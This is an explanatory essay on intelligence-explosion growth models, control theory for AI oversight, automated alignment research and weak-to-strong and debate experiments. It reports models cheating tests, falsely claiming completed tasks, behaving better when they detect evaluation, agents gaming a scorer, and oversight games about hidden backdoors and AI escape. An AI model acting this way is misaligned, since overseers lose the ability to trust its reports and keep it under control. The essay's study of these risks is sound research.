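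Davidson and Houlden ran a growth model many times, drawing its inputs from ranges they considered plausible. The range for r was 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They assumed that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster as soon as AI systems took over the research, and that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 powers of ten before reaching a limit. They estimated a probability of about 60 percent that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These are years at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more computing power, whereas the explosion would rely on software alone.

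At the low end of the range for r, 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the one before, while at the high end, 3.6, it takes about 40 percent less time. Because the range is so wide, the probabilities reflect judgement about the inputs more than measurement. They apply only once AI systems have completely taken over AI research, so they are not forecasts for a laboratory where people still choose the experiments.

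### Harder ideas

A common objection is that new ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

However, the growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Even at r = 2, the sixth doubling takes 5.7 times as much research as the first. It is quicker only because the AI systems by then work 32 times as fast. Chip companies had to hire more researchers because better chips did not directly produce them. Harder ideas would prevent an explosion only if the difficulty grew faster than the supply of AI research.

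The objection is stronger if r falls over time. Cunningham and his co-authors describe how this could turn an explosion into a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI systems can improve only one of them. If they cut that step's computing power by a factor of 100, training still needs just over half the original total, so its efficiency has not quite doubled. Further improvements to that step would save almost nothing.

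Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI systems to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. AI systems might therefore make the easy improvements quickly and then progress more slowly.

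They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broad capabilities that affect the wider economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI systems could get better at AI research rapidly while improving much more slowly at tasks with little good training data. Such systems could be difficult to control even though they would not be superintelligent, because programming is among the skills most likely to improve quickly and many of the tools for constraining AI systems are software.

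A spurt is less dangerous than an unlimited explosion, but it may still be too fast for a safety check to keep up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even a temporary acceleration would be notable. If it ended after four fast doublings, the laboratory would then have time to catch up, provided nothing irreversible had already happened.

### Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power on the final training runs of models it released, and most of the rest on experiments. A million AI systems doing this research with a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

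How serious this is depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can replace the other fairly easily and below 1 when each is of limited use without the other. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while computing power stays the same, and the two inputs initially matter equally. With an elasticity of 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 1, it rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it does not quite double, and adding more AI researchers would never make it double.

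Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the mix of the two changed with their relative prices. In their basic model, labour and computing power were good substitutes, which would allow an intelligence explosion. In a second model, they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and found that labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back.

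The answer therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can test most ideas on small models, better software lets them run more tests on the same chips. Davidson has made a version of this argument and adds that AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully. If a laboratory stopped adding chips, its largest models would also stop growing, so the experiments would not need to keep getting bigger. However, some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and a laboratory often cannot tell which ones will fail without a large, expensive run.

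Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote with others, calls their findings inconclusive and suggests that laboratories could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so the laboratories could instead use AI agents in place of the extra researchers, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence, but there is currently little public data of any kind.

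Computing power could also limit how much a laboratory gains from the ideas it already has. Hans Gundlach and his co-authors found in 2025 that improvements in training algorithms had helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which capability equals training computing power T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T², and better algorithms make no difference until the laboratory gets more chips.

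They also suggest that laboratories may instead have found algorithms that suit large models because the laboratories expected to keep buying more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. A laboratory that could not buy more chips would search for algorithms that make better use of a fixed supply. The past bias towards large models is therefore evidence for a bottleneck, but it does not rule out AI researchers finding a way round it.

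### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The simple growth model assumes that AI supplies research effort in exact proportion to software efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors drop this assumption and break the loop into three links: research effort raises efficiency, efficiency raises AI capability, and capability raises research effort. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1 percent, and multiply the three together. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips.

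They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Judging by past models, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r equal to 1, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

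No one has measured that effect directly, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

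Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers reported it themselves. Research output also rises by less than engineers' speed does, because research takes more than engineering labour. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining now but appears to be getting stronger.

The calculation averages over 16 points, which could hide a recent acceleration. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but each recent point would have added about 19 percent, well above the 15 percent threshold. An average below the threshold is therefore weak evidence about the next model.

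The threshold also depends on disputed data. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. The loop would then already be self-sustaining if engineers were four times as productive. If they were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds.

However, research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and his co-authors assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the tools have become much more valuable. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, r is lower than 1 and the loop needs a stronger contribution from AI to sustain itself.

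Even if an acceleration were confirmed, we could not use it to predict when a superintelligence would arrive. If the past relationship held, the six doublings in the earlier illustration would add about 27 index points, compared with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But nobody knows how many points separate current systems from a superintelligence, or whether the index would still be meaningful at that level.

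### Slow physical processes

AI progress also depends on chips, factories and power stations, which take longer to build than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes feedback loops in software, chip design and chip production. AI systems could design better chips and eventually run the factories that make them. The two chip loops could keep progress going after software improvements ran out, but a new chip takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build.

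Investment connects the loops even if AI never runs a factory. A company with better AI can earn more, buy more chips and data, and use them to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops add to the software loop. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade out by itself, but investment loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would bring the total to 1.1 and make the acceleration self-sustaining. This acceleration would be slower than a purely software-driven explosion, and people would have more chances to intervene, because data centres need land, power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

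The need for physical experiments could slow an AI system's progress. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that a more intelligent system can choose better experiments but still has to wait for the results. He models intelligence as the probability β that an agent picks the most productive idea available rather than one at random. If a fraction p of the ideas are productive, the agent picks a productive one with probability β + (1 − β)p.

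If one idea in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds on 91 percent of its attempts, while a less intelligent agent with β = 0.1 succeeds on 19 percent, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive ideas become rarer, approaching but never exceeding ninefold (0.9 / 0.1).

Luuk then simulated agents searching for improvements in a digital setting, where each test took one unit of time, and a physical setting, where each took 100. Even an agent with β = 1, which never wasted a test when a productive one was available, took 902 units to finish in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. An agent can therefore be far faster than other agents and still take years to develop a new drug or material.

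This result comes partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. β cannot exceed 1, which limits how much intelligence can help, and the ninefold limit depends on the values chosen for the two agents. The model also fixes the time per test, whereas a real superintelligence might replace some experiments with simulations, design quicker ones or run thousands in parallel. It could not remove every delay, because cells take time to grow and concrete takes time to set, but nobody knows how much time it could save.

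Physical delays would do little to slow a fast software loop because, as Luuk accepts, purely digital work largely avoids them. People could add delays by requiring approvals. When Luuk made ten steps in the digital simulation wait for authorisation, the advantage of the agent with β = 0.9 over the one with β = 0.1 fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Approvals take the same time for both agents, so they slow the faster one proportionally more. But the simulated agents always waited for approval, while a real agent with access to its own software might find a way round it.

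## Why a control method built for one system can fail on the next

Like Luuk's approval rule, any control method depends on assumptions about how a system behaves and responds to correction. Engineers call these assumptions a model. A thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold relies on a very simple model, in which the heater warms the room. If an electrician mistakenly connects the thermostat to an air conditioner, it will make a cold room colder even though it is working as designed.

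Something similar can happen when a developer replaces one AI system with another. The control method stays the same, but it relies on a model of the old system that may not fit the new one.

### How many responses a controller needs

The law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of different responses a controller needs. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the study of control in machines and living things, worked it out in the 1950s. Suppose the same response always gives different outcomes for different disturbances. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the controller then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 4. To get the same outcome every time, it needs 12 responses.

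The law does not rule out people controlling a system much more complex than themselves, because one response is often enough for many disturbances. A circuit breaker cuts the power whatever caused the overload. An off switch likewise halts an AI agent whether it was deleting files or copying itself, though someone still has to know when to use it.

The law matters more when overseers want the system to keep working, because they then need different corrections for a forged test result, a leaked password and a biased answer, and need to know which has occurred. A successor with new abilities adds disturbances. If the number of disturbances rises from 12 to 24 and the overseers still have 12 responses, they can no longer guarantee a single outcome.

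### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, went further and tried to prove that a controller needs a model. They counted a regulator, their word for a controller, as successful if it made outcomes vary as little as possible. Their proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a regulator that keeps variation to a minimum. Suppose that in some state of the system it sometimes uses one response and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
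2. Using the response with the more common outcome more often would reduce the variation. The regulator therefore wasn't the best possible, which contradicts the assumption.
3. In each state, then, all the responses it uses lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them.
4. What remains is a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call this a model of the system.

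The paper's title overstates its theorem, which covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby accept that others can be just as successful, though "unnecessarily complex". Their definitions of a model and of success are also weak. A regulator that always gives the same response would count as a model, and a driver who crashed every time would count as successful because the outcome never varied. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

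One of those premises is that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities. Conant and Ashby note that if the probabilities change slowly, the best regulator has to change with them. The theorem therefore does not support using an old control method on a new system.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of starting conditions from which it and its surroundings never leave the acceptable states. An observer can always describe such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop meets the definition, and its only "belief" is that the door's position is acceptable and will remain so.

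The doorstop shows that a controller can work without a detailed understanding of what it controls, which is encouraging for people who hope to control a superintelligence. But it holds the door only while friction is stronger than the push, so the same doorstop might slide on a heavier door.

Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but its skin can also sense cold air and trigger a response before the blood cools. A regulator that responds only to errors can never eliminate them, because it needs an error to act on. AI incident response also starts after an error, so it works only for errors that people can repair.

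### A controller with late readings

Delay makes a wrong model more dangerous. The following example is an illustration of the arithmetic and not a model of real AI. Let x be how far a system has moved from where people want it. Without any correction, x grows by a factor of a at each step. A controller subtracts k times the deviation, but it gets each reading one step late:

x(t+1) = a x(t) − k x(t−1)

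If the readings arrived on time, x would be multiplied by a − k at each step, so some value of k would work for any a. With the delay, x shrinks toward zero only if k is below 1 and a is below 1 + k. To see why, suppose x is multiplied by the same factor z at each step. The equation becomes z² − az + k = 0, which has two solutions, and both must be smaller than 1 in size. Their product is k, so k must be below 1. The larger solution then stays below 1 only if 1 − a + k is above zero, which means a must be below 1 + k.

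If k is too small, the deviation outgrows the correction. If k is too large, the controller overshoots, because it is correcting a deviation that has already changed. At a = 1.5, any k between 0.5 and 1 works, but at a = 1.8, only values between 0.8 and 1 work. When a is 2 or more, no value of k works.

A better controller can forecast the missing step. It estimates the current deviation by doubling the last reading and subtracting the correction it has made since, and then subtracts twice that estimate. If a is exactly 2, this removes the deviation. But if a is 2 + d, the deviation follows x(t+1) = d x(t) + 2d x(t−1), which shrinks to zero only if d is below 1/3. The controller therefore fails once a reaches about 2.33, only 17 percent above the value its designers assumed.

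The table shows the deviation over ten steps, starting from 1.

| Controller | True a | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, k = 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Simple, k = 0.7 | 2 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.4 | 46.5 | 111.4 |
| Simple, k = 1.2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| Forecasting, set for 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecasting, set for 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
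| Forecasting, set for 2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

The forecasting controller also fails if the true value of a is 1.5 or less, because its corrections are then too strong. It would even destabilise a system with a = 0.9, which would have settled down by itself, so a more aggressive control method is not always safer.

The value of a depends on the overseers as well as the system. If a deviation grows by 40 percent a week, a is 1.4 for a team that reads last week's results and acts every week, 1.96 for a team that takes two weeks over each step, and 2.74 for one that takes three. Shortening the oversight delay can therefore help as much as slowing the system down.

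Engineers also build adaptive controllers, which estimate values such as a while running. In this example, the controller could calculate a from two successive readings and the correction made between them. This works as long as a stays constant long enough to measure and the readings are accurate, but AI systems can violate both conditions.

### How AI systems can break the model

Developers write tests for the problems they can think of, but a new system may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) points to several safety failures in leading models over the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. For example, some models trained to reason through problems can reason their way out of following their safety training. Developers testing models that did not reason at length would have had no particular reason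 to check for this.

Training can also make a check less informative. Suppose reviewers can catch nine out of ten kinds of fault, and the developer trains the next model until those nine kinds disappear. The new model has fewer faults, but equally skilled reviewers cannot catch any of those that remain, so the developer learns almost nothing about them from a clean review.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this kind of pressure to concentrate errors among the ones people are least likely to notice. They cite developers' own evaluations of recent models on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. Because impossible tasks can't be passed honestly, these rates don't describe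 ordinary work, but they do show that a passing score doesn't mean the task is finished.

A model that can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better during the test than in normal use. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. If a successor is better at picking up such clues, it could score higher than the earlier model even though its ordinary behaviour is the same or worse.

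Finally, AI systems increasingly help to train and test their successors. In the delay example, *a* was a fixed number that did not depend on the controller. When a developer uses one model to write the training data and grade the answers for the next, the old model becomes part of the controller, and its faults can affect both the new model and the tests used to check it.

### Small losses over many generations

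Suppose each generation of AI keeps 98 percent of its predecessor's fidelity to what people originally intended. About 82 percent would be left after ten generations, and about 55 percent after 30. A developer who compared a new system only with the one before it would see a loss of 2 percent.

The 2 percent figure is invented, and nobody knows how to measure fidelity on a scale like this. Real losses might also cancel out, or come mostly from one generation. The calculation shows only that a large total change can go unnoticed when each system is compared just with the previous one.

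An independent check stops losses from building up indefinitely if it compares each generation with the original standard and repairs some of the accumulated loss. If it repairs half of the loss each time, fidelity never falls below about 96 percent and returns to at least 98 percent after each repair. Even a check that repairs only a tenth of the loss keeps fidelity at about 85 percent. The check can therefore be quite poor and still prevent a collapse, provided it works equally well on every generation.

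The check also has to be independent of the systems it examines. If each model grades its successor by its own idea of what people wanted, the standard drifts with the models, and fidelity after 30 generations is still about 55 percent. People could instead test against a fixed set of examples, use a separately developed model, or examine the system themselves. But a fixed set would not cover new abilities, and a separately developed model might share much of the system's training data and many of its blind spots.

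People can also lose the ability to make repairs. If 2 percent is instead the chance that each new generation is dangerously misaligned and nobody notices, there is a 45 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 generations. The next check might come too late for people to fix the problem, especially if the misaligned system is by then helping to run the check.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

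Checking each new generation of AI systems takes a lot of skilled work, and people may not be able to do it quickly enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) fears that if AI speeds up the development of new capabilities while safety still depends on a small number of human researchers, those researchers will run out of time. One proposal is to have AI systems do the checking, along with the rest of the research on how to align their successors.

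Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Jan Leike the idea of a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building this AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people can't build an aligned superintelligence without help, they might still manage to build the research system and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

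He separates this from "hand-off", in which people no longer play any meaningful part in making sure the research is safe and sound. People could keep evaluating a research system's work even if it was better at research than them. He would start with empirical research, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much.

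Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that using each AI system to help assess the next could fail even if none of the systems is scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the process they describe, people and copies of Agent N study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. An honest mistake in one assessment could lead the developer to deploy a misaligned system, which would then help assess its successor.

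They think such mistakes are likely because alignment research involves many judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model, and judge how much it shows about behaviour that matters.

Researchers also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming, but which may all rest on one theory of how such agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the researchers start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If they all depend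 on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it falls only to 33 percent. Researchers who mistakenly treated the papers as independent would therefore badly underestimate the risk, even if each paper were sound.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same errors, which may not look like human errors. The copies would also produce far more research than people could read, and some of it might use arguments that no human can follow. People currently choose the measures of success that AI agents try to improve, as in Anthropic's trial of automated alignment researchers. If agents begin to choose the measures, a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relies on it.

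Scientists have usually recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to recover, because the experiment that exposes their mistake could be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

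One reply is that reviewers can give unreliable research less weight. If they know that much of the AI's work is poor but can't tell which parts, they might treat a million AI-written papers as equal to a few thousand human ones. The plan would then produce less progress than its supporters hope, without necessarily making anyone overconfident. This is a good reply as long as the reviewers discount the research enough, but a company eager to release its next model has a reason to discount it too little.

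Carlsmith replies that other sciences have similar problems. He argues that companies that want AI to do biology or computer science also need to tell good research from bad, so they will spend heavily on solving this. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one critic answered that many scientific errors are conceptual, even in fields with plenty of experiments. He had found two estimates of how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain signalling chemicals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. He argued that repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers, because one of them rested on a false assumption about what the experiment measured. Carlsmith replied that coming up with such an explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that experiments can then test it.

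The critic then raised a harder problem. A person can usually check an AI's report that a paper is missing an important idea, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that this is just as true of AI systems that search for better model designs, so it does not show that alignment research is harder to automate than other research. That seems right, but the consequences differ, because a company that overlooks a better design loses some efficiency and can look again later. Carlsmith agreed with another commenter that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate, which is one reason he also wants developers to slow down.

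Bowkis and colleagues also think the problems could be solved. They suggest testing AI researchers on finished projects whose results came out after the models' training data ended, so that people already know the right answers. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. Finally, they want better scalable oversight, the methods by which weaker overseers judge stronger systems. Existing methods split a hard question into easier ones, but do not deal well with answers that share the same hidden error.

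Conitzer considers full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms". If people handed over all the work, building the automated researcher would be their last piece of alignment research. After that, the combined system would either be aligned with humanity or not, and people would have no further say. He allows one possible exception, a system that faithfully simulates human beings and so in effect keeps consulting them, but notes that this is not currently feasible. He accepts that some automated alignment work would be better than nothing if self-improvement went ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

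The objection is strong against hand-off, but "contradiction" overstates it. People would still have to solve one alignment problem themselves, but Carlsmith argues that aligning a research system of roughly human ability may be much easier than aligning a superintelligence. It may still be too hard, because the system would have to stay aligned while designing successors more capable than itself.

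Conitzer's objection has less force if people stay involved, but he doubts that they could keep up with the speed and complexity of the process. Carlsmith suggests letting the automated research run while people evaluate the results and step in only if they find a problem. People would then learn about problems after a delay, but this could work if each new system had to wait until they had finished checking the research behind it. If the research system could deploy its successor first, people would be checking the work of a system that had already been replaced.

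## Experiments in which weaker overseers check stronger systems

Researchers have no superintelligence to test oversight on, so they study a similar gap in ability on a smaller scale. A small AI model, or a person without specialist knowledge, supervises a more capable model on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the supervisor doesn't. The experimenters can then count how often the supervisor was right, which they couldn't do with a superintelligence working on problems that people have never solved.

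The supervisor's chances of success depend on the size of the gap in ability, whether the stronger model is trying to mislead, and whether the task has a clear right answer. All three are likely to be more favourable in an experiment than with a superintelligence.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate answers, so that the model gives more answers like the highly rated ones. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and they can't do that reliably if the answer is a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when the supervisor often gets the ratings wrong. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family:

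1. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find the best it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and this ceiling the student had recovered:

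gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 percent of questions right, the ceiling is 90 percent, and the student reaches 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, which they could not have done by copying them perfectly. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because a large model has already learned a lot in its earlier training, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. The type of error also matters. If a supervisor mislabels three examples in ten at random, the mistakes have no pattern for the student to learn, but if it always approves false answers that sound confident, the student can learn to give such answers.

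On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, the stronger models recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 percent when the two models were closer in size. They recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This result is the most relevant one because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

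Two changes helped with some tasks. One was to reward the student for trusting its own confident predictions even when the labels disagreed. On the language tasks, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent where the gap was widest, but it would also strengthen any confident predictions that were wrong. The other was to train in steps, with each model labelling examples for a somewhat larger one. This helped with chess, made little difference to the language tasks and did nothing for predicting preferences.

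Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superintelligence could be harder than supervising the models in their experiments. Their large models had learned from text written by people, which already included human-level performance on this kind of task, while a superintelligence might use knowledge that nobody has written down. A superintelligence would probably also be very good at predicting human judgements, so it could learn to give the answers people would approve of instead of the correct ones. GPT-4, by contrast, may have been poor at predicting a much smaller model's mistakes.

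*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that strong models rarely show as much of their ability when new examples differ from those on which the supervisor learned the task. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that, in these conditions, confident but wrong labels can destabilise the strong model's training. People overseeing a superintelligence would face the same kind of change, because they would be judging work unlike any they had judged before.

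In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had achieved a much better result. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a preference-prediction task and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000. However, both the supervisor and the student were very small models. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

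The agents also had help that human overseers would lack. They could submit unlimited attempts to a scoring program that held the correct answers, and keep whatever worked. Sometimes they raised their scores without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, for example, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made the supervisor's labels unnecessary. With a superintelligence, people could run such a search only on questions they could already answer, and would then have to hope that the winning method worked on the others. When Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of question, the best one worked for both maths and code, but the other worked only for maths.

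### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach is to help the supervisor make fewer mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A judge who could not find an error alone might still recognise it once the opposing debater points it out. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong.

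*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

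Debate raised people's accuracy at choosing a true statement over a false one from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. A single adviser made no significant difference. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0), so the claim needs more evidence.

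Debate was less reliable with AI judges, which developers would probably need because training can take far more judgements than people can provide. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When a panel of similar judges disagreed, a minority with the right answer switched answers more often than a minority with the wrong one. In more diverse panels, a minority with the wrong answer switched more often.

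These mixed results fit with earlier ones. Carro and colleagues reviewed past experiments and found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but otherwise did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. They add that, according to Elasky and co-authors (2026), debate without such a text helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superintelligence would easily meet that condition, but the judge would also have to follow its arguments, which would get harder as the arguments became more advanced.

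Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, can help an overseer more than debate does if the adviser is honest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the adviser made AI judges more accurate about Covid and climate claims when it argued for the truth, and much less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. Debate produced smaller gains but was more robust, which matters because an overseer usually doesn't know whether the adviser is honest.

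Researchers have also started using debate to train models. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and co-authors (2026) improved models' mathematical reasoning this way, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and co-authors (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method that uses AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

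### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how an overseer's chances change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other. They rated the players in Elo points, a system best known from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is D points higher, the overseer wins with this probability:

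1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The overseer wins half the time against an equal, about 9 percent of the time against an opponent rated 400 points higher, and about 1 percent of the time against one rated 800 points higher.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability separately from its rating in a game, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For each game, they estimated how much an increase in general ability helped each side.

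They used these estimates to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them and all must succeed. The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
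|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is arguing for the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7 percent, but that is a poor result because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the gap between overseer and system widens, although in debate they level off near 50 percent.

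An invented example shows how the size of the gap and the number of steps interact. Suppose the overseer wins the game 91 percent of the time against an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game.

| Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% (2 steps) |
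| 800 points | 9% | 33% (4 steps) |
| 1,200 points | 1% | 19% (6 steps) |

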